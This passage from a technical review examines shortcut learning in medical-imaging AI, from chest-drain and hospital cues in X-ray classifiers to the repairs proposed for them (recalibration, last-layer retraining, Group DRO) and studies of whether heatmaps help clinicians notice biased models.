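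Chest films seem to be especially difficult. On a separate set of only chest films, 36 of them with a lesion, the gaps for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were between 0.00 and 0.08, meaning that erasing the lesion had almost no effect on how often they reported a finding. However, the set is small, and some questions in the study asked only whether there was any abnormality, so "yes" could still be correct for a film with several diseases after one of them was erased.

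Some erasures were also incomplete. Two specialists, each reviewing images from their own field, still saw the finding on 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 images they accepted as erased, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time (95% interval 32 to 56%), so leftover traces do not fully explain the models' reports. Gurram and colleagues did not identify what the models were responding to, but on a chest film, other signs of illness are an obvious candidate.

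Newer models have improved on plain grey images. None of the nine reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. Their instructions allowed this request, whereas Asadi and colleagues gave no such instruction, so the two results are not fully comparable. Progress on erased lesions is less consistent. Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.47 against 0.38) and reported fewer findings on lesion-free images (9% against 27%), but GPT-6.1 Sol did no better than GPT-6 Sol.

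Gurram and colleagues also trained a small open model on erased and control images, with limits similar to those of the RoentMod training. Their model reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and was still right on 85% of the images that had a lesion. But on unedited colonoscopy images with and without polyps, it did no better than the model they had started from. It also missed all 100 collapsed lungs in a new set of chest films. Only 54 of the roughly 7,000 chest questions in its first stage of training had mentioned collapsed lung, and the correct answer to 80% of those was "absent", so the model may have learned to answer from the condition's name rather than from the image.

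### Patient history as the new hospital mark

Doctors read a film together with the patient's history, and a model that does the same is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, examined what happens when the film and the history disagree. They used 1,000 Boston films and the accompanying clinical text. Half the films were normal and half showed one of five conditions other than pneumonia. They replaced either the text or the film with that of a patient with the opposite label. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original patient's label.

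| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original film and text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Film only | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Original film, opposite text | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Original text, opposite film | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Adding the film to the text did not improve accuracy, and when the two conflicted, both models almost always followed the text. The earlier calculation with a lung sign and a hospital mark applies here too. For GPT-5, the text's accuracy of 0.83 corresponds to log-odds of 1.59, and the film's accuracy of 0.67 corresponds to log-odds of 0.71. If each cue's reliability were the same for every patient, an ideal predictor would follow the text in every conflict. With the opposite text, it would be right 17% of the time, which is almost exactly what the two models scored.

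Depending on the text therefore helps as long as records are as reliable as they were in this dataset, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital's software retrieves an outdated report or another patient's. Restrepo and colleagues also tried telling the models to prioritize the film over the text, which made no meaningful difference.

Irrelevant history affected the leading models much less. The researchers gave the models as many as five invented earlier reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reworded the request in this experiment, while several open models often gave different ones.

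Relevant but wrong text also misled later models. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) had ten models choose among 12 labels for each of 240 chest films. GPT-5.5 was right 30.4% of the time from the film alone. Its accuracy rose to 70.8% with a preliminary note that supported the correct label, and fell to 10.8% when the note was rewritten to suggest a particular wrong one. Across all ten models, when misleading text overturned a correct answer, the new answer matched the text's suggestion 74.6% of the time. The figure was 17.6% for misleading images, such as another patient's earlier film or an arrow pointing to the wrong place. The text therefore steered the models towards a specific answer rather than just confusing them. But the models read the films poorly even without text (Claude Opus 4.7 scored 21.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.3%), so some of the correct answers that the text overturned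 were probably lucky guesses.

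## Chest drains and collapsed lung: repairing a model after training

Researchers test many methods for correcting shortcut learning on models that detect collapsed lung rather than pneumonia. The shortcut in collapsed lung is a chest drain, a tube that people can see on the film and label. Pneumonia models can rely on features that identify the hospital, which are spread over the whole image and much harder to locate.

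In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain to let the air out. The drain is a consequence of the disease, but it appears in the image only because a doctor decided to treat the patient. A classifier that relies on drains therefore detects pneumothorax in patients who have already been diagnosed. It misses untreated patients, who are the ones in danger because a pneumothorax can be fatal unless it is treated, after which it is usually harmless.

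### How much the drain helps a classifier

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the shortcut by going through the mistakes of a public copy of CheXNet. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on films without a drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the pneumothorax films in the NIH test set for drains. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated.

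Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with a network trained on 24,000 Stanford films. They tested how well it could tell two sets of pneumothorax films, one with drains and one without, from the same 300 films showing neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax films showed drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH films, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. A drain looks much the same in any hospital, so this is another shortcut that an external test can miss if most of its positive films show drains.

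The gap does not prove that the networks used the drain, since the pneumothoraces that doctors choose to drain may also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports more direct evidence from two datasets. Even among patients who had no pneumothorax, the model gave higher pneumothorax scores to films with drains.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained to match chest films with medical text. They froze its image network and attached 17 linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the network's output at successive depths. On NIH films, the last probe had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

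This does not mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains than CheXNet did. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared drained pneumothoraces with all the films that had no pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues also split the films without pneumothorax by drain, so their 0.840 appears to compare only films with drains. A drain cannot help a model rank films that all have one, just as a hospital mark cannot help within a single hospital. The probes' confidence on the groups diverged only in the last few blocks of the network, which Pedersen and colleagues interpret as a sign of a small, localised shortcut. But most of that divergence was between films with and without pneumothorax, as it would be in any working classifier.

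The drain labels are also doubtful. People labelled the pneumothorax films, but a network labelled the rest. It marked 46% of the test films without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems far too many. It also missed drains in three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors mix films with and without drains, which makes any gap between the two groups look smaller. In the human labels, 63% of the pneumothorax films have a drain, instead of 80%. The lower share fits the older results better, since the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 is 0.88 with a share of 63% and 0.91 with 80%.

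### Shortcut learning as a calibration problem

Most remedies, such as adversarial training, try to remove the cue from the network's internal representation. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) leaves the network unchanged and corrects its scores instead.

The training data was built from CheXpert so that 75% of the films with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the films without pneumothorax had none. If the two classes are equally large, 75% of the films with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain. Cross-entropy is lowest when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies within each group the network can recognise, so ordinary training pushes the average score towards 0.75 on films with a drain and 0.25 on films without one. On test films where half of each group has a pneumothorax, these scores are too high for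 films with a drain and too low for films without one.

A standard formula converts a score *r* from a group with prevalence π to the score it would be at a reference prevalence π*:

new score = (π*/π) · r / [(π*/π) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) · (1 − r)]

Suppose a film with a drain scores 0.75 and the reference prevalence is 50%. The first term is (0.50/0.75) × 0.75, or 0.5. The second is (0.50/0.25) × 0.25, also 0.5, so the new score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The original score equalled the prevalence among films with drains, so the appearance of the lungs had provided no evidence either way. A film without a drain that scored 0.25 also moves to 0.5.

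The correction can reverse the ranking of two films. Suppose the model scores a film of a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax at 0.60, and a film of a patient with an untreated pneumothorax at 0.40. The formula divides the first film's odds by 3 and multiplies the second's by 3, giving scores of 0.33 and 0.67. The corrected ranking would be the same with any other reference prevalence.

Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group instead of applying the formula directly. Each curve used held-out films from that group, with equal total weight given to those with and without pneumothorax. This adjusts for prevalence and also corrects other calibration errors.

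### What recalibration recovered

Kina and Petersen measured AUC separately on films that fit the shortcut, which show both a pneumothorax and a drain or neither, and on films that contradict it, which show only one of the two. A classifier that relied only on drains would score 1 on the first set and 0 on the second. The table gives the results for networks trained in the ordinary way. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are medical foundation models, which the researchers kept frozen while training a small classifier on top. SIIM-ACR is a second collection of films, from a pneumothorax competition.

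| Model | Films that fit: before | after | Films that contradict: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The DenseNet had learned more than how to find drains, although its AUC of 0.23 before recalibration was far worse than guessing. If its score had depended only on the drain, all films with the same drain status would have had the same score, and recalibration would have made all the scores equal, giving an AUC of 0.5. Instead, the AUC after recalibration was 0.73 on both sets. Because recalibration adds no information about the lungs, the network must already have been scoring films with a pneumothorax higher than others with the same drain status, and the drain's effect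 on the scores had hidden this. Kina and Petersen conclude that the disease features remain in the network's representation and that its final classification layers are the bottleneck. The evidence supports a slightly stronger conclusion, because information about the disease also reached the final score.

The network's results before the correction are also close to those of an ideal predictor. Suppose that the lungs alone would support an AUC of 0.77, that their evidence follows a bell curve both in patients with a pneumothorax and in those without one, and that the network always detects a drain. A drain is three times as common with a pneumothorax as without one, so the ideal predictor multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by 3 when there is a drain and divides them by 3 when there is not. Its AUC would be 0.99 on films that fit the shortcut and 0.23 on films that contradict it, almost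 exactly the DenseNet's results. This suggests that the network combined the two cues much as its training data justified, and that the shortcut comes mainly from the statistics of that data and not from a failure of optimisation.

The results in the other rows are more mixed. If the correction worked perfectly and the two groups were equally hard to read, the two AUCs would be about equal afterwards. With the foundation models, the AUC was much higher for the films that contradict the shortcut, so the correction seems to have gone too far and given films with drains scores that were too low. On SIIM-ACR it did not go far enough. Kina and Petersen also proposed a training penalty on differences in average score between films with and without drains, calculated separately for patients with and without the disease. This also worked well, but recalibrating a network trained with the penalty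 usually made it slightly worse, and they could not explain why.

Some of this unevenness may be due to chance. Each test set had 100 films, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, so an AUC of 0.73 could be off by about 0.14 in either direction. Repeating the training ten times does not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of test films. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is much too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between methods could be.

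The CheXpert drain labels came from another network, trained on the labels of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. That network's AUC was only 0.84 on 60 balanced films, so Kina and Petersen kept just the films it was most confident about. This probably reduced labelling errors, but it may also have selected for conspicuous drains, which are easier for a model to use as a shortcut than the drains on ordinary films.

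A hospital using the method would have to know whether each new film shows a drain, because films with and without drains need different corrections. If a drain detector misclassified a film, the system would multiply the odds by 3 instead of dividing them by 3, or the reverse, and the corrected odds would be off by a factor of nine.

Recalibration also does less for untreated patients than the AUCs suggest. Each group's curve shifts its scores but normally keeps their order, so the model ranks patients without a drain no better than before. The benefit comes from using one threshold for everybody. At a threshold of 0.5, the model missed the untreated patient who scored 0.40, but catches that patient after the correction raises the score to 0.67. An emergency department where hardly anyone has a drain yet could get the same benefit by lowering its threshold.

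### Retraining the last layer

An older repair also assumes that the disease features survive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call it deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from every combination of label and cue.
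3. Freeze the whole network except its last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced images.

The last layer sets how much each feature counts, so replacing it can make the model rely less on the drain and more on the lung, but only if the earlier layers still represent the lung.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by training a network on pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test pictures that included mismatched backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network evidently represented the birds well, though this may have been due to earlier training. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a network trained only on everyday photographs and gave it a new last layer for Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%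 without any other training on the task.

The pictures of digits above cars and trucks, which Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, are a harder test. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the type of vehicle from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone, but they could not when the digit always matched. A few exceptions in the training data seem to be enough for a network to learn a difficult feature, even if it makes little use of that feature in its predictions.

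DFR has had mixed results on medical images. On the NIH drain data, Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining the last layer often brought little improvement, and they suggest that the network had already weighted its features correctly. Their measure was the lower of two AUCs, one for pneumothoraces with drains and one for those without, each compared with all films without pneumothorax. This measure does not separate patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax from the other patients without pneumothorax, so it could miss false alarms caused by the shortcut. In Kina and Petersen's more skewed data, DFR improved the DenseNet, to 0.45 on films that contradicted the shortcut and 0.81 on films that fit it, but recalibration did better. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also tested DFR on medical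 data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

### Giving the worst group more weight

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes the training objective by giving each combination of label and cue a weight, which rises when the loss on that group is high. Training therefore concentrates on the groups that the model handles worst. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. When they gave both networks a new last layer, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1% respectively. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features, rather than the features themselves.

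Delzer and Bender compared the two repairs under harsher conditions. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. As in the pneumonia case, the cue is the hospital, and the two hospitals' images differ in colour. In one version, each hospital supplied 98% of one class. In the other, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancer images came from one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four groups and, after the slash, accuracy in the worst group.

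| Method | Both classes skewed | Only cancer skewed |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% |
| New last layer (DFR) | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% |

Group DRO looks stronger, particularly for the worst group, but the comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. The smallest groups had only eight training images, so Delzer and Bender fitted DFR's new last layer to eight images per group. These came from the original training set instead of a held-out one, and in most of the datasets the network already classified its training images perfectly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On pictures of ovarian follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR had the higher average (82.7% against 79.2%).

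Both methods require a group label for each image they use, but the most consistent method in the study does not. It adds counterfactual images to the training set after an expert, or in this study a second network, has checked them. However, it did not improve average accuracy on the second version of Camelyon17.

### When every training film fits the shortcut

DFR and Group DRO both need images that contradict the shortcut. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen medical image model, using 1,152 films in which every pneumothorax came with a drain and no other film had one. The resulting classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced films.

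To repair the classifier, they used 600 other films with equal numbers of every combination. They subtracted the average representation of films without drains from the average for films with drains, and treated the difference as the direction that encodes the drain. They then retrained the classifier on the original films, penalizing it whenever a change along that direction altered its output. This closed most of the gap between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data.

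In a second version, an AI agent (Claude Opus 5.5) looked for the shortcut. It received 120 features that separated films with and without pneumothorax, and scored how likely each was to be spurious. It picked out drains, as well as heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When Fel and colleagues penalised several directions derived from these features, the classifier performed as well as one given balanced training, and in some cases better.

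The agent was given no drain labels, but the experiment still depended on them. The films used to derive the directions came from the balanced set of 600, and the researchers chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labelled patients. With 25 test patients per group, an accuracy of 56% could be off by about 19 percentage points. Even so, the result is promising for cues that nobody thought to record.

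### Applying the repairs to a hospital cue

Recalibration is easier when the cue is the hospital, because the hospital where a film was taken is always known. In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. If the pooled model were calibrated at each hospital, a score of 0.342 at Mount Sinai or 0.012 at NIH would indicate that the lungs add no evidence beyond the hospital's prevalence. The formula would give both films the same score, removing a factor of about 43 between their odds.

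Adjusting both hospitals' scores to a shared reference prevalence would remove most of the advantage that the pooled model gained by sorting films by hospital. It would not help a doctor at either hospital, because the ranking of patients within each one would stay the same. It could even do harm, because if Mount Sinai's patients really do have pneumonia more often, a higher starting probability is correct for them and the adjustment would make their scores too low. Using each hospital's true prevalence would be better, but that requires knowing how much of the difference in recorded prevalence came from the labelling. A new hospital belongs to neither training group, so it would need its own labelled films to fit a correction.

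Either DFR or Group DRO could be applied to the pooled model, since the archive records where each film came from and both hospitals have films with and without pneumonia. The smallest group is the 1,353 NIH films with pneumonia, far more than Delzer and Bender had. Unlike recalibration, these repairs can change how the model ranks patients within a hospital, so they might improve detection at each hospital. They would not correct the labels, and they would balance only the hospitals in the archive.

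Penalising a direction is harder to transfer to models that rely on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. Fel and colleagues got better results with eight directions than with one, even though a drain is a single object. The features that identify a hospital probably take up many more directions and overlap with the appearance of the lungs. An agent that inspects features could plausibly find lettering and borders, but a slight difference in contrast is much harder to recognise.

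These methods, like the earlier remedies, could not repair the COVID-19 models without X-rays of the missing combinations. DFR and Group DRO would have two empty groups, and the recalibration formula would divide by zero because prevalence would be 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

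## Whether heatmaps and clinicians catch the shortcut

Most of these repairs require somebody to notice the shortcut first. Developers often look for one with a saliency map, or heatmap, and doctors may see these maps too. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to let clinicians review a model's logic. Heatmaps can often confirm a visible cue that somebody already suspects, but they are much worse at revealing an unsuspected one. In a large randomised study, they did little to protect doctors from a biased model.

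### What a heatmap computes and leaves out

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used three common methods:

- The input gradient, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, measures how much the model's score *f* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter or darker.
- Integrated gradients work like the Expected Gradients maps of DeGrave and colleagues, which multiply an average slope by the pixel's difference from a reference, but they use one blank image as the reference instead of real films.
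- Occlusion blanks out one square of the film at a time, here in a grid of 15 by 15, and records how much the score changes.

Integrated gradients give no importance to a pixel that equals its reference value. If the reference image is black, an empty black corner looks irrelevant even when the absence of a letter there strongly affects the score. Occlusion can miss a cue that appears in several places, because covering one copy leaves the others visible.

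Doctors in the randomised study saw a fourth kind of map, Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. For a film of 224 by 224 pixels, DenseNet-121 ends in a grid of 49 squares, with about a thousand channels that each respond to a different pattern. The value of a square is

map(square) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(square))

Here Aₖ is the response of channel *k* in that square, and αₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to that channel. Software enlarges the grid and lays it over the film in colour.

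The heatmap sums the channels' contributions at each location, so it doesn't show how much each channel contributed. If a channel for white patches and a channel for the grain of a particular scanner each contribute 1 in a square over the lung, the map shows 2. It would also show 2 if either channel contributed all of it. Because the map gives only the location, a bright spot over a consolidation doesn't establish that the model detected the consolidation, though a radiologist will naturally assume it did.

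Cues that cover the whole film are even harder to see in a heatmap. In DenseNet-121, the heatmap's 49 values add up to the score, apart from a constant, if none of them is negative. Suppose the film's contrast contributes 0.1 in every square and a consolidation contributes 1.0 in one. Contrast then supplies 4.9 of the 5.9 points, or 83%, but the heatmap shows one bright square, at 1.1, over the consolidation. The other 48 squares are at 0.1 and look almost blank.

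### Planting a cue and looking for it

Checking whether a heatmap is right requires knowing what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted misleading cues in the training images themselves. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, which the networks used to estimate bone age, they stamped a hospital tag, "MGH", on every X-ray of a child before puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

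To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if this moved more than 85% of the images to the class linked to the cue, and as clean if each cue moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The "ideal" map in the table highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation are variants of the input gradient.

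| Comparison on hand films | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged films, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged films, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against clean model, films without tags | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model did not use it as when it did, so a highlighted marker is weak evidence of a shortcut. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. The methods may also perform poorly on chest films, where contrast and sharpness are likely shortcuts.

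The bottom row represents somebody who does not know about the tag and looks only at films without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. The figures clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, whose maps looked much the same for both models. The other three methods produced different maps, but the person would need a clean model for comparison to notice this, and two separately trained networks might differ anyway. The scenario is also rather harsh, because anyone who browsed the archive would come across tagged films. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

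Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept the user chooses affects a prediction. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, but had trouble detecting the blur. When the user tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the results did not distinguish the shortcut model from the clean model.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 out of 5 when shown any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

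Some models have explanations built in, and these may do better with visible cues. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes one such model, which produces a picture for each disease showing the features that count towards it. When "CXR-ROOM1" was stamped on CheXpert films that showed an enlarged heart, the text was clearly legible in the picture for that disease. It also appeared faintly in the picture for oedema, although nobody had linked the tag to oedema. The two diseases often occur together, so the cue had spread from one label to the other. Someone who had never heard of the tag could have spotted it in these pictures, but a difference in contrast would not show up as readable text.

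Viviano and colleagues tested whether a model with a better heatmap also works better on new data. They first used 500 artificial pictures with one or two crosses. The position of a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the number of crosses, and the test pictures reversed the corners. An ordinary network relied on the box and had a test AUC of 0. Another network trained on pictures in which the researchers had scrambled everything except the crosses. It learned to count the crosses and worked well on the test pictures, but its heatmap still highlighted the box.

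Viviano and colleagues linked the disease in medical images to the hospital or to the view, and changed the link between training and testing. Penalising networks for using features outside an expert's outline of the relevant region improved their performance on the shifted data. However, how well a network generalised was not strongly related to how closely its heatmap matched the expert's outline. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a particular part of the image.

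### Doctors with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help the clinicians who would use such a model. Their randomised study, published in JAMA in 2023, enrolled 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination results, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

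The first two vignettes had no AI and measured baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's scores, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three a biased one. The trial registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the built-in biases, of which each participant met one:

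- a high pneumonia score for every patient aged 80 or over
- a high heart-failure score for every patient with a body-mass index of 30 or more
- a high COPD score for every film to which the researchers had applied an image filter

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. 226 participants were randomly assigned to see heatmaps as well, and 231 were not. BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, another copy of the registration, specifies Grad-CAM maps for any score above 50 out of 100. The biased models' maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The age-based model's maps, for example, highlighted low bone density. The researchers had predicted that such maps would help clinicians recover part of their accuracy.

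Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from baseline in percentage points.

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, as expected from models built to give high scores. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps raised accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points before rounding, which was not statistically significant. Heatmaps may still help a little, but a real gain of 2.3 points would offset only a fifth of the loss.

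Jabbour had thought the heatmaps were obvious and was surprised that they made so little difference. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour's explanation that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. Clinicians may also have assumed that the model had a good reason for highlighting a wrong location, since a bright area does not show what the model found there.

The comparison between heatmaps and no heatmaps is strong evidence because the researchers assigned the heatmaps at random. The changes from baseline are somewhat weaker evidence because the vignettes without AI always came first. The study was an online survey with no real patients, and the participants were younger than average for the profession. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, and radiologists might be quicker to question a heatmap that highlights bone.

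The 11.3-point figure does not estimate the harm in an ordinary hospital, because participants met a biased model in half of the AI vignettes and each bias applied to every patient in a group. Real shortcuts can be weaker, which also makes them harder to spot. But participants had little chance to discover the pattern in three vignettes, whereas a doctor who used the same software for months might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80.

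### Hiding the doubtful predictions

If clinicians cannot recognise a wrong prediction, the software could withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses. This time the errors were the model's ordinary mistakes, not a planted bias, and the clinicians saw no heatmaps. One group saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the second group saw this message or would have seen it.

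| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The fall from 62% to 50% confirms the earlier finding that wrong predictions mislead clinicians, although both results come from the same research team. Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Participants had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the disease was present, but some may still have taken it to mean that the disease was absent. They may also have focused on the diagnoses for which they saw a score.

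The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A hospital would not have those diagnoses and would have to guess which predictions to hide, and a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only slightly more treatments with AI than without it (2 points more, compared with 13 for the others). However, this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people.

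### Comparing heatmaps across models

Newer tools try to replace the inspection of single heatmaps with a test on a whole dataset. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduce one called OSCAR. In their chest X-ray experiment, the disease was pleural effusion and the cue was the patient's sex. They chose 10,000 training films so that nearly all the women had an effusion and nearly all the men did not, with only 50 exceptions. The procedure has four steps:

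1. Train the suspect model on the skewed films, a reference model on films where sex and effusion are unrelated, and a third model to predict sex.
2. Make a Grad-CAM map of every test film for each model, divide it into blocks, and rank the blocks by importance.
3. Take the median rank of each block across all the films, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Measure how closely the suspect model's ranking follows the sex model's, after removing whatever the reference model's ranking can explain.

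The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added exceptions to the training films. But a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features of the skewed and balanced models about equally well (AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91 for the first design). OSCAR therefore measures something closer to a model's use of the cue than to the cue's presence in its features.

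The significance tests are less convincing. Grad-CAM produces a map of only a few dozen values per film. The researchers enlarged this map and divided it into more blocks than there were values, so neighbouring blocks are not independent. The tests shuffle the blocks as if they were independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

OSCAR confirmed a planted cue rather than discovering an unknown one. It works without an outline of where the cue lies, and even when people cannot see the cue, but it requires every patient's sex and a balanced set of training films. Anyone with those can detect the shortcut more simply by comparing accuracy across the four combinations of sex and disease. Unlike that comparison, OSCAR also locates the cue, and on chest films it found the cue spread widely.

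This also limited its use for repair. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the blocks associated with the cue. On celebrity photographs, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% for the first design. On chest films, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for that design and fell from 35% to 33% for the other.

### Attention heads that respond to printed text

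A vision transformer cuts a film into patches, and components called attention heads weight the information from each patch before combining it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of one such network for unusually narrow focus. On a film with printed text in the corner, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of the text, compared with about 0.5% if it had weighted all 196 patches equally. The same head gave the top left corner more than twice as much weight per patch as the centre in 62% of 200 films from GitHub-COVID and 79% of 200 NIH films.

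They then painted over the corner with realistic texture. In the films where the head had weighted the corner heavily, its weight on the lungs rose by about half, while in the others it barely changed. This is good evidence that the head responds to the text. The text was not added for the experiment, but earlier work on chest films had already given clear reason to suspect it.

There is no evidence that the head affects diagnosis. The network had learned from everyday photographs, so the head's response to text cannot have begun as a shortcut for disease. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the corresponding head in a version trained to diagnose chest films, 4.9% of predictions changed for films where the head favoured the corner and 5.2% changed for the rest. When they disabled two more heads, those figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%.

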